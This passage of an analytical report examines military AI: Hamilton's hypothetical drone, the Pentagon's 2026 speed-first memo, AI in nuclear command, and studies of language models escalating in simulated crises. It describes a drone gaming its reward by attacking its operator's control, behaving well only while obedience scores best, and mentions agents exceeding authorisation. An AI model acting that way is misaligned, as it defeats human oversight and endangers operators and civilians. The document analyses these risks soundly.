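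Hamilton's version doesn't fully make sense, because a drone that can't fire without explicit permission would gain nothing by killing the person who gives that permission. Killing the operator would help only if the drone treated silence as permission or could change its own rules. The War Zone raised the second possibility, and asked why the designers hadn't blocked all attacks on friendly forces or included a separate way to shut the drone down.

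Requiring explicit permission would be a good fix, but it has two weaknesses. A drone that has to wait for permission becomes useless when an enemy jams the radio, so armed forces have a reason to let some drones continue without permission. And if the drone gets points only for attacks that the operator approves, it could still raise its score by making doubtful targets look certain.

### Would anyone build Skynet?

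One argument against fearing a real Skynet, the rebellious computer in *The Terminator*, is that no military would want a weapon with its own agenda. It would be useless to commanders and dangerous to their troops, so they would refuse to buy it, or get rid of it at the first sign of disobedience.

Much of this is convincing. Armed forces have strong reasons to care about control, probably stronger than a chatbot company's, because their own people are the first to suffer when a weapon goes wrong. Nobody is likely to order a weapon that sets its own goals. This reasoning also fits today's missiles and guns, which cannot plan.

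But people who want an obedient machine can still build a disobedient one, as happens in the film. The argument also requires commanders to recognise a disobedient machine before they deploy it, and JASON had found that the methods for checking this were immature.

Patriot shows that armed forces don't always act on the warnings they get. The US Army's own tests had shown that the missile system's software misclassified some objects, but the Army sent it to war anyway, with crews who trusted it, and it shot down allied aircraft. The fault was of a familiar kind, in a system the Army had operated for two decades. A subtler fault in new software would be easier to miss, especially if the people in charge were in a hurry. The Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 ranked the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend, below the risk of moving too slowly.

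The argument also overlooks machines that are neither obedient nor rebellious, such as Hamilton's imaginary drone. It kept its goal of destroying missile sites but pursued it more single-mindedly than its trainers wanted. They wanted it to destroy only the sites they approved, but they gave it points for destroying sites whether or not they had approved them. A commander who insisted on a drone that put its assigned goal above everything else might get one that behaves this way.

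### When the machine works but the goal is wrong

In principle, the accident view covers this kind of failure too. Nobody intended Hamilton's drone to attack its operator, so the attack would count as an unintended engagement under the directive, in the same category as the Patriot failures of 2003. Testers also have to look for unexpected behaviour, whatever causes it.

Accidents and revolt need different remedies. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. That works for a system that makes mistakes, because a Patriot battery does nothing to stop its crew from correcting it. In Hamilton's story, the drone attacks the operator's control over it, so giving him more chances to say no would give the drone more reason to attack him.

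The danger also has to be estimated differently. The Patriot arithmetic assumes that mistakes are accidents that happen at some average rate, which testers can try to measure. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal might behave perfectly as long as obedience gives the best score. In a test where the operator approves every target, Hamilton's drone would gain no points by attacking the operator. It might pass a thousand such tests and fail the first time someone told it to stop. Testers could catch this by having the operator refuse some targets, but they would have to think of the problem first.

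So far, known weapon failures look more like Patriot's than the one in Hamilton's story. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. This was a real loss of control, but it doesn't show that the drone was pursuing a goal. Outside the military, AI laboratories disclosed several cases in 2026 in which their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised.

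After the Patriot accidents, the Army held inquiries and revised the software to address many of the faults. Hawley's team helped evaluate the new version. Learning this way requires an accident small enough to recover from and a machine that doesn't interfere with its own repair. Both conditions are safe to assume for a missile battery, but less safe for a capable planning program that directs many weapons at once.

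## The argument that falling behind rivals is the greater danger

A person can accept that military AI will cause accidents and still want the Pentagon to adopt it quickly, on the grounds that losing a war to China would be worse. American officials have argued along these lines for about a decade. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will field weapons and command software that act faster than people can.
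2. A force that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't.
3. Losing a major war would be worse than the accidents that come with moving fast.
4. So restraint is the greater risk.

Unlike JASON's argument, this one doesn't depend on AGI being far away. Someone could even believe that advanced AI is very dangerous and conclude that the United States should get it first.

### Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

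General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the problem its best-known name, the "terminator conundrum", in January 2016. He meant the question of what to do about a machine that could kill and had "an intelligence of its own", and how anyone could be certain what it would do. The transcript of his talk, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), shows that he thought engineers could already build vehicles that drove, sailed or flew themselves, and that the hard question was whether to let them attack.

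The moderator suggested that a smart sea mine was an early example. Selva disagreed, calling such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent", because engineers write down the signal that sets them off and test the result. He was willing to let a weapon learn what a target looks like and then identify one, but a person had to decide to attack it. Directive 3000.09 does not make the distinction that mattered to Selva, between weapons that follow written rules and weapons that have learned to recognise their targets.

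Selva's "Terminator conundrum" about autonomous weapons included rivals from the start. Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* quotes him asking where people want to cross the line "and who crosses that first?" The Washington Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016) reports that in August he predicted somebody would break any convention against such weapons, and said the United States needed to do "something" to punish whoever built them. But he didn't conclude that the United States should build them too. European Security's *DoD Studies 'Terminator' Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says* quotes him calling the decision to let a machine use violence "a fairly bright line that we are not willing to cross".

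In July 2017, Senator Gary Peters put the argument about falling behind rivals to General Paul J. Selva. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017), Peters said that adversaries often ignore the moral questions Americans worry about, and he mentioned reports that Russia planned weapons that would use neural networks to find and attack targets. Selva expected "a raucous debate" in the Defense Department over taking humans out of the decision to kill. He wanted to keep them in because the law of war requires attacks to be proportionate and discriminate, and he didn't think it reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He said the United States should still study such weapons so that it could find and exploit their weaknesses.

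He also argued that people might otherwise "unleash on humanity a set of robots" they didn't know how to control. He thought this was "way off in the future", but also something to deal with "right now". JASON had made much the same forecast six months earlier and concluded that the fear was uninformed, whereas the country's second-highest-ranking officer took it seriously, at least in this answer at a confirmation hearing.

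Both men spoke as if Directive 3000.09 required a human in every decision to kill, so Selva was defending a stricter limit than the directive actually set.

### Teams of people and machines

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense in the same years, wanted much more AI in the armed forces. His plan was the Third Offset Strategy. An "offset" is a technology, together with a new way of fighting, that makes up for a rival's strength without matching it tank for tank. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, described two earlier ones:

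| Offset | Rival's strength | American answer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1950s | Soviet numbers and geography | Nuclear weapons for the battlefield | The Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, and the threat stopped being believable |
| Second, 1970s | Soviet attacks in successive waves | Precision-guided weapons | Rivals neared parity, and the technology spread to Iran and Hezbollah |
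| Third, 2010s | Guided missiles as long-ranged and accurate as America's | Teams of people and machines, using AI | China and Russia were already turning to military robots |

Neither of the earlier leads lasted. The search for an edge can also weaken control over weapons. When the US sought the first lead, the Army planned to give battalion commanders a small nuclear missile and the authority to fire it, which Work called "a scary thought".

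Work preferred to keep people involved in the third offset, which he summed up in May 2016 as "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", according to DSIAC's *DOD’s Third Offset Strategy* (2016). The same year he assured an Air Force audience that the Pentagon was trying to speed up human control of forces, not build "Skynet", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Having a person check a machine's decisions assumes that the person's judgment helps more than the delay hurts. Suppose a machine can decide in one second and a person needs ten more to check its answer. Those ten seconds could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, but they make no difference when the target is a bridge or an ammunition depot that will still be there tomorrow. The premise that slower decisions lose is therefore true only in some kinds of fighting, and the race argument tends to rely on the example of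 missile defence, where armed forces have automated the shooting for decades.

Work knew that his bet might fail. He once asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, repeated the question in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 but had no neat answer either.

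In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to keep pace with China. She wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles. That would be especially likely with swarms, because a pilot can perhaps direct several drones but can't approve each move of a thousand.

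### "Speed wins"

Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument bluntly in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. A chatbot that flatters its users instead of correcting them is slightly misaligned, and Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which attacked its own operator, is badly misaligned. Hegseth didn't define the word, and elsewhere the memo uses "aligned" and "aligns" only in the ordinary sense of one policy agreeing with another. He could conceivably have meant that offices shouldn't wait until all their plans match, but the technical meaning is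 likelier in a document about fielding AI models. Even then, the sentence doesn't prove that the Pentagon has accepted the risk of weapons escaping human control, because he didn't say how much misalignment he would accept.

The sentence is reasonable for much of what the memo covers. One of its seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. A bad summary of a travel policy might waste some time, but waiting two years for a better model would waste far more. But Hegseth applied the same ranking of risks to Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and mistakes there can't be undone. Another project, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Breaking Defense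 suggested that this might include software that coordinates defences against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed.

Several of the memo's orders could also weaken the checks meant to catch misaligned systems. Hegseth wanted suppliers' newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing by anyone outside the company that made them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The memo did not repeal the human-judgment standard in Directive 3000.09, as Human Rights Watch had feared it would, but the directive isn't a statute, and it's unclear whether the board could waive parts of it.

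Hegseth described the newest models as "more robust every day", so an old model that testers have studied for a year might be less reliable than a new one they have barely seen. Quick updates also let engineers fix faults sooner. Both are fair arguments for updating quickly, but someone has to find the faults before engineers can fix them.

The memo gives no estimate of either risk and names no rival country. Hegseth wrote that the United States should "build on its lead", which suggests he thought it was ahead, and a country that is ahead can usually give up some of its lead to allow time for testing.

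### Project Agincourt

Hegseth then turned to reorganising the department around drones. Earlier in 2026 he put ground drones, most drone ships and the software for swarms under a single manager, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, that manager also oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing drone office. Project Agincourt, which is to plan the new Autonomous Warfare Command, builds on this arrangement. Inside Government Contracts, the National Law Review and Vincent give the main dates:

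| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2026 | Hegseth tells Congress that he will soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, a rank below the main military commands |
| 30 September | He announces plans for a full command under a four-star officer and creates Project Agincourt to prepare it |
| 1 October | The Army orders new autonomous units and faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028 |
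| 30 November | The project's leaders set deadlines for the coming weeks |
| 4 December | Deadline for guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 1 October 2027 | Deadline for the command to begin operating |

Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. In early December 2026 the command was still a plan. The president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate has to confirm its commander. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line, but the final bill may not include it. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't grant new powers, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

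The name comes from the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in expensive armour. Vincent points out that France later won the war, which rather fits the history of offsets.

### What is the United States racing against?

The archers stand for low cost rather than quick decisions. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should lose more money in each fight than the United States does. Scharre's example is the Black Sea, where Ukraine used drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

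China's autonomous weapons are therefore a secondary reason for the United States to build its own. In 2015, Work worried most about an opponent with as many accurate long-range missiles as the United States, and he mentioned Chinese and Russian robots as a further reason for urgency. Replicator was likewise meant to counter China's ships and missiles with thousands of drones. The Pentagon would still want those drones if China gave up autonomous weapons.

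A need for large numbers of drones doesn't automatically require taking people out of the decision, which weakens the race argument in one way. An armed force can have plenty of cheap drones while people continue to choose the targets. Jamming makes that harder, but a person can still choose the target before launch. The need for numbers also makes a bargain with China more difficult, because a ban on both sides' autonomous weapons would leave China with its advantage in conventional forces and take away part of the American answer to it.

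Rivals' autonomy is real, however. Scharre (2017) writes in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* that Israel sold its radar-hunting Harpy drone to China, which has reportedly built a copy. Bondar and Mande write in their CSIS paper that software for coordinating drones and directing force is already in service in Ukraine and Russia, and they want the United States to close the gap faster.

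Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term, since AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget when he spoke to Rodriguez. The share may already be higher. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million. The Pentagon's requests for drones and defences against them total roughly $74 billion, nearly 5% of a proposed $1.5 trillion budget. But most of a drone isn't AI, and Congress would still have to approve the money, so the requests are better evidence of a rush into drones than of an AI race.

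Scharre thinks the real contest is over adoption. He argues that in past military revolutions, having a new technology first mattered less than working out how to use it, as armies had to do with the tank. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, similarly complained to Bajak in 2023 that the department was struggling to adopt even the previous generation of machine learning.

Hegseth would agree with much of this. He ordered the department to measure adoption rates, hold continuous field experiments and get feedback from operators within days. But if victory goes to whoever uses AI best, using it well includes knowing when to distrust it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had adopted automation thoroughly but lacked practice in noticing its mistakes. A target for "deployment velocity" gives officials little reason to provide that practice.

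### How a race can cause the accident

Suppose properly testing a new weapon takes a year. If two rivals both test, neither gains a lead and accidents are rare. If only one skips testing, it gets a year's head start, so each has a reason to skip it, particularly if it suspects the other will. If both skip it, each has made a defensible choice given what it feared, but both are worse off than if they had tested, because neither has a lead and their weapons are less reliable.

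The accidents could also be larger than those armed forces are used to. Scharre (2018) lists failures that repeat across many systems among the risks of autonomous weapons. If 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance per day of attacking the wrong target, and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten will go wrong each day, and commanders can plan for that. But if they all run the same software, and a condition that occurs on one day in a hundred confuses it, all 1,000 will go wrong on that day and none on most other days. The daily average is ten in both cases. Testers who saw only a few good days could easily conclude that the drones were flawless.

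Scharre also worries about how two sides' machines would react to each other. Trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes by responding to one another faster than people could follow, and exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading. He fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way, with nobody able to stop it. He expects warfare on that scale to be decades away and thinks armed forces still have choices about how they get there, but he admits he doesn't know how anyone would limit the speed of war.

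Competition in software might also make wars more likely. Countries can count each other's ships and aircraft, and a weaker one may decide not to fight. It's very hard to tell whose swarm has the better algorithms without fighting, so both sides might expect to win. Scharre thinks AI might also make wars less likely, because sifting satellite pictures with it could make surprise attacks harder to prepare. He isn't sure which effect is stronger.

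Whether these dangers outweigh the danger of falling behind depends heavily on how bad the worst accident could be. Suppose moving fast cuts the chance of losing a major war by two percentage points. If the worst accident would be about as bad as losing, moving fast is worth it as long as it adds less than two points to the chance of that accident. If the accident would be a hundred times worse, the limit drops to 0.02 points, which is far too small to measure. Hegseth's ranking is easy to defend when the likely accident is a capsized tugboat, but much harder if the accident could be a nuclear war or an AI that nobody can switch off. The argument therefore depends on the unstated claim that AI isn't an existential threat.

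Work's own priorities are also somewhat at odds with racing rivals. He said in 2015 that nothing could match the destruction of a war between great powers, and that the new technology was meant to prevent one. By that standard, a faster weapon that would win such a war could still be a mistake if it made the war more likely.

### Does restraint by one side achieve anything?

Defenders of moving fast reply that American restraint would bind only Americans. That factual claim is correct. By November 2023, neither China nor Russia had signed the US-initiated voluntary pledge on responsible military AI, according to Bajak. The United States cited the need to stay ahead of both countries when it declined to support a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, The Cipher Brief reports.

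Some restraint benefits a military whatever its rivals do. Testing a missile battery until it stops shooting at friendly aircraft, for example, gives China no advantage. The argument about falling behind is therefore stronger against limits that would give up a real advantage, such as a ban on automatic missile defence, than against demands for more testing or better-trained crews, which critics and defenders of autonomous weapons could both support.

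Selva thought that limits were useful even if others broke them. He said in 2016 that until countries agree on limits, they have no baseline for judging whether someone is on the way to violating a convention. He also suggested looking for weaknesses in rivals' autonomous weapons, which was an alternative to copying them. Jamming, decoys and cheap interceptors might beat a fast machine that makes bad decisions.

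Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch goes further in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Asked about the attitude that "if we don't build it, they will", she answered that the United States was neglecting its power to set norms. She cited the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions, which other states agreed without some of the major military powers, and argued that those powers eventually follow such norms. Her precedent is weaker than she suggests, because the United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty. It may show that a norm can spread among smaller countries and embarrass the large ones, but that would do little to reassure an admiral worried about China.

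## Nuclear launch and escalation

American leaders promised to keep a person in the loop for nuclear weapons before the country's main rival had agreed to such a limit. Pentagon policy on drones and missile batteries is looser. It requires only "appropriate" human judgment, which a commander may exercise hours before an attack.

### What the United States has promised

In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and assessments that reach the president before a decision, and "executing" covers the steps between the president's order and the launch. Officials could still exempt some programs by deciding that they aren't "critical", such as one that filters satellite data before anyone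 sees it. Biden restated the position in October 2024 when he issued a memorandum on AI and national security, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024).

A month later Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point.

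Congress then put a version into law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly defence act. It is now US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and the "principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, rather than just not objecting.

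| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | Actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out | Policy that a later president can change |
| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement with no inspections or penalties |
| Section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision | A statute, but one that says "should" and sets no penalty |

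The commitment with the widest scope is therefore one of the easiest to abandon. Only Congress can repeal the statutory provision, but it doesn't address human control of warning systems. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop it, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. That claim is too strong, because the provision is a statement of policy that makes nobody responsible for checking whether this happens.

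President Trump rescinded Biden's AI memorandum in June 2026, but that did not affect the statute. In August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still counted the United States, China and Russia among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that humans will stay in control. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

China agreed to similar language two years after the United States, which counts against the claim that American restraint binds only Americans. But this may have been an easy case because the United States was giving up something it didn't need. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms control officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States doesn't.

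### What the nuclear command wants from AI

US Strategic Command runs the country's nuclear forces. It depends on a network of satellites, radars, computers and radios that carries warnings to the president and orders back to the forces. Much of this network is old. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that the command's leader, Admiral Richard Correll, described a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation at its 2026 symposium, which includes updating the network and integrating AI. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that advanced systems could inform leaders faster but a human must always make the decision.

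Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the data. In Section 1638, Congress also saw promise in AI for protecting warning and communication networks, planning strikes that cause less unintended damage, and modelling how the weapons in the stockpile would work.

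In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence, conventional planning and office work. They said work on the nuclear network's cybersecurity continued.

Several of these plans could change what the president believes during a crisis or how long the president has to think, though none would let a machine decide to launch.

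### How AI could help start a nuclear war without rebelling

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Better software might have avoided that mistake, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare real attacks are, as with Patriot. If a surprise attack comes once in a thousand years and a false alarm once in ten, making false alarms ten times rarer would still leave ten of them for every real attack. An officer who has seen the new system get everything right for decades may be less inclined than Petrov to doubt it. The danger is greatest during a crisis, when a real attack is more likely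 and a false alarm is easier to believe.

The most obvious benefit of AI is that it could save time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If checking a warning takes ten minutes and AI cuts that to five, the president gets five more minutes to think. But AI could also reduce that time. ChinaTalk's interview covers whether future AI could make the oceans "transparent", allowing a rival to find missile submarines. A country that no longer trusted its submarines to survive a first strike would have more reason to launch its missiles as soon as it got a warning.

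A government might even want to give up some control. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that threats backed by automated systems can be more believable, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. That reduced control also makes the threats dangerous.

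Deception could also lead to escalation. An enemy might hide a real launch with a trick like the one that made an image classifier label JASON's panda a gibbon, and a third party that wanted a war might use a similar trick to fake a launch. Even suspecting that this was possible could make a government nervous about waiting.

Finally, officials may trust AI's advice too much, as Patriot crews trusted their screens in 2003. Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a plausible use in which a staff officer gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A general would then choose among options the model had written. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaders who come to rely on AI advice might act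 on it with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't cover this, because a human would still make the decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

How bad this would be depends partly on the advice, and researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment with models that are now obsolete. Eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

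GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, which for GPT-3.5 in the peaceful scenario came to 1.2 nuclear actions per two-week game. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time. One of its outputs justified this with "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell that version to the military, so the other four models are a fairer guide.

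Elbaum and Panter replied that simple precautions help a lot. They repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral, and asked it to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and its nuclear actions fell to zero. Without the instruction, it had averaged only 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across all ten games, so the drop to zero is weak evidence by itself. The fall in the overall score is more convincing. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but a test of one small model is limited support for that conclusion. A different instruction could presumably also make a model more aggressive.

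Payne's study used much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

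In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that a random "accident" in the game turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

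Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

The rules probably explain some of the violence. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model could launch alone and win. The scenarios also pushed the models to act. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and one of the two leaders had a reputation for high risk tolerance, so playing that leader cautiously would have been out of character. But the rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 held back in most of its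 games that had no deadline, even though this made it lose.

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, which develops military AI for the US government, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

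Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of these answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts but not others.

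The gap between Payne's 95% and Jensen and colleagues' 2% arises partly because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. At 10% per decision, the figure would be 96%. Decisions within a game affect one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a model that rarely chooses nuclear weapons can still use them in most long crises.

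### Why a game may not predict real advice

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and his models played leaders rather than advisers. An adviser can ask for more information, suggest a private message to the enemy or admit uncertainty. Jensen and colleagues' models had to pick from a list, so they couldn't do these things either. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

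The stakes were invented too. A model has no family to lose even in a real nuclear war, so it isn't clear that real stakes would make it more careful, though they would affect the people reading its advice. A military system would also have its own instructions, secret documents and perhaps extra training, any of which could change its answers. The language it reasons in may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

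For these reasons, the experiments are not a sound basis for estimating how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack. They are better evidence that a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even when the results are reassuring. Real nuclear crises have deadlines, and a tester who saw GPT-5.2 only in games without one would have thought it almost too peaceful.

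### A danger that doesn't need a revolt

JASON dismissed the existential threat from AI because machines with aims of their own were far away. None of the routes to nuclear war described here needs such a machine. A warning program with no aims could misread a cloud and help start a war that, in the words of the Nuclear Posture Review, "could have catastrophic effects for the United States and the world". Someone can consistently believe that AI will never rebel and still want to keep it away from the launch decision, which is roughly US policy. But that position is much narrower than the claim that AI won't threaten humanity, and the government's own nuclear safeguards are a good reason not to confuse the two.

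## Demands for a fixed limit: the Geneva treaty talks and Anthropic's contract terms

The United States promises to keep a person in control of nuclear launches but has refused a comparable rule for other weapons. In 2026, about 100 governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Both attempts to impose a rule from outside were mainly responses to the fear that weapons will kill the wrong people.

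### Judgment and control

Supporters of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control". Governments have not agreed on a definition, but it roughly means that a person must understand what the weapon will do where they use it, limit what it can attack, where and for how long, and be able to step in if the situation changes. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of control. It also argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

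The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is easier to satisfy, because a commander may do all the judging before launch. An example shows where the two standards differ. Suppose a commander has thirty attack drones that fly without a radio link because the enemy is jamming. Aerial pictures show an enemy column in a zone five kilometres across. She clears the swarm to attack military vehicles there for one hour. Each drone compares its camera images with vehicles it has learned to recognise, and the drones divide the targets among themselves.

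Under Directive 3000.09, this swarm is an autonomous weapon because nobody selects the particular vehicles, so it would need both senior reviews. The officials could approve it if the tests had gone well. On the day, the commander could exercise her judgment by studying the pictures and deciding that the zone holds enemy vehicles and few others.

Meaningful human control is harder to satisfy. A car doing 30 km/h crosses the zone in ten minutes, so after fifty minutes the traffic may have changed completely, and the commander can't call the drones back. She may not know how the program would classify a farmer's green lorry. If 60 civilian vehicles pass through during the hour, and the program has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for a military vehicle, the chance that it picks out at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

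Most campaigners would therefore reject this swarm. They might accept one that flew for five minutes over empty desert while being watched by an officer who could stop it. The Pentagon could approve either swarm.

Many campaigners also want a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The swarm targets vehicles, even though they have people inside, so it would probably face restrictions rather than a ban. The distinction makes some sense because a tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas a soldier on foot may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, in which case nobody may attack him.

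"Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", so a treaty that used the word without explaining it would have the same weakness as the directive. Britain has said that it opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but a speaker at a hearing recorded by the UK Parliament warned that the difficulty lay in the details of what counts as an autonomous weapon. The advantage of a treaty is that it could spell out limits on time, area and targets that no government could rewrite alone.

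### Is the existing law enough?

The United States and Russia are among the countries that oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. That law is international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. Under it, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

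There is a good case for this position. The law already prohibits any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, whether a computer or a person guides it. The rules concern what an attack does, so they don't go out of date when the technology changes. A ban could also outlaw a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than the alternative. Russia made a similar point at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

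The American delegation told the same meeting that governments needed to do more work on how the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and suggested that governments voluntarily share how they meet their legal duties. So the United States accepts that the existing law needs explaining, but does not accept that binding rules need to be added to it.

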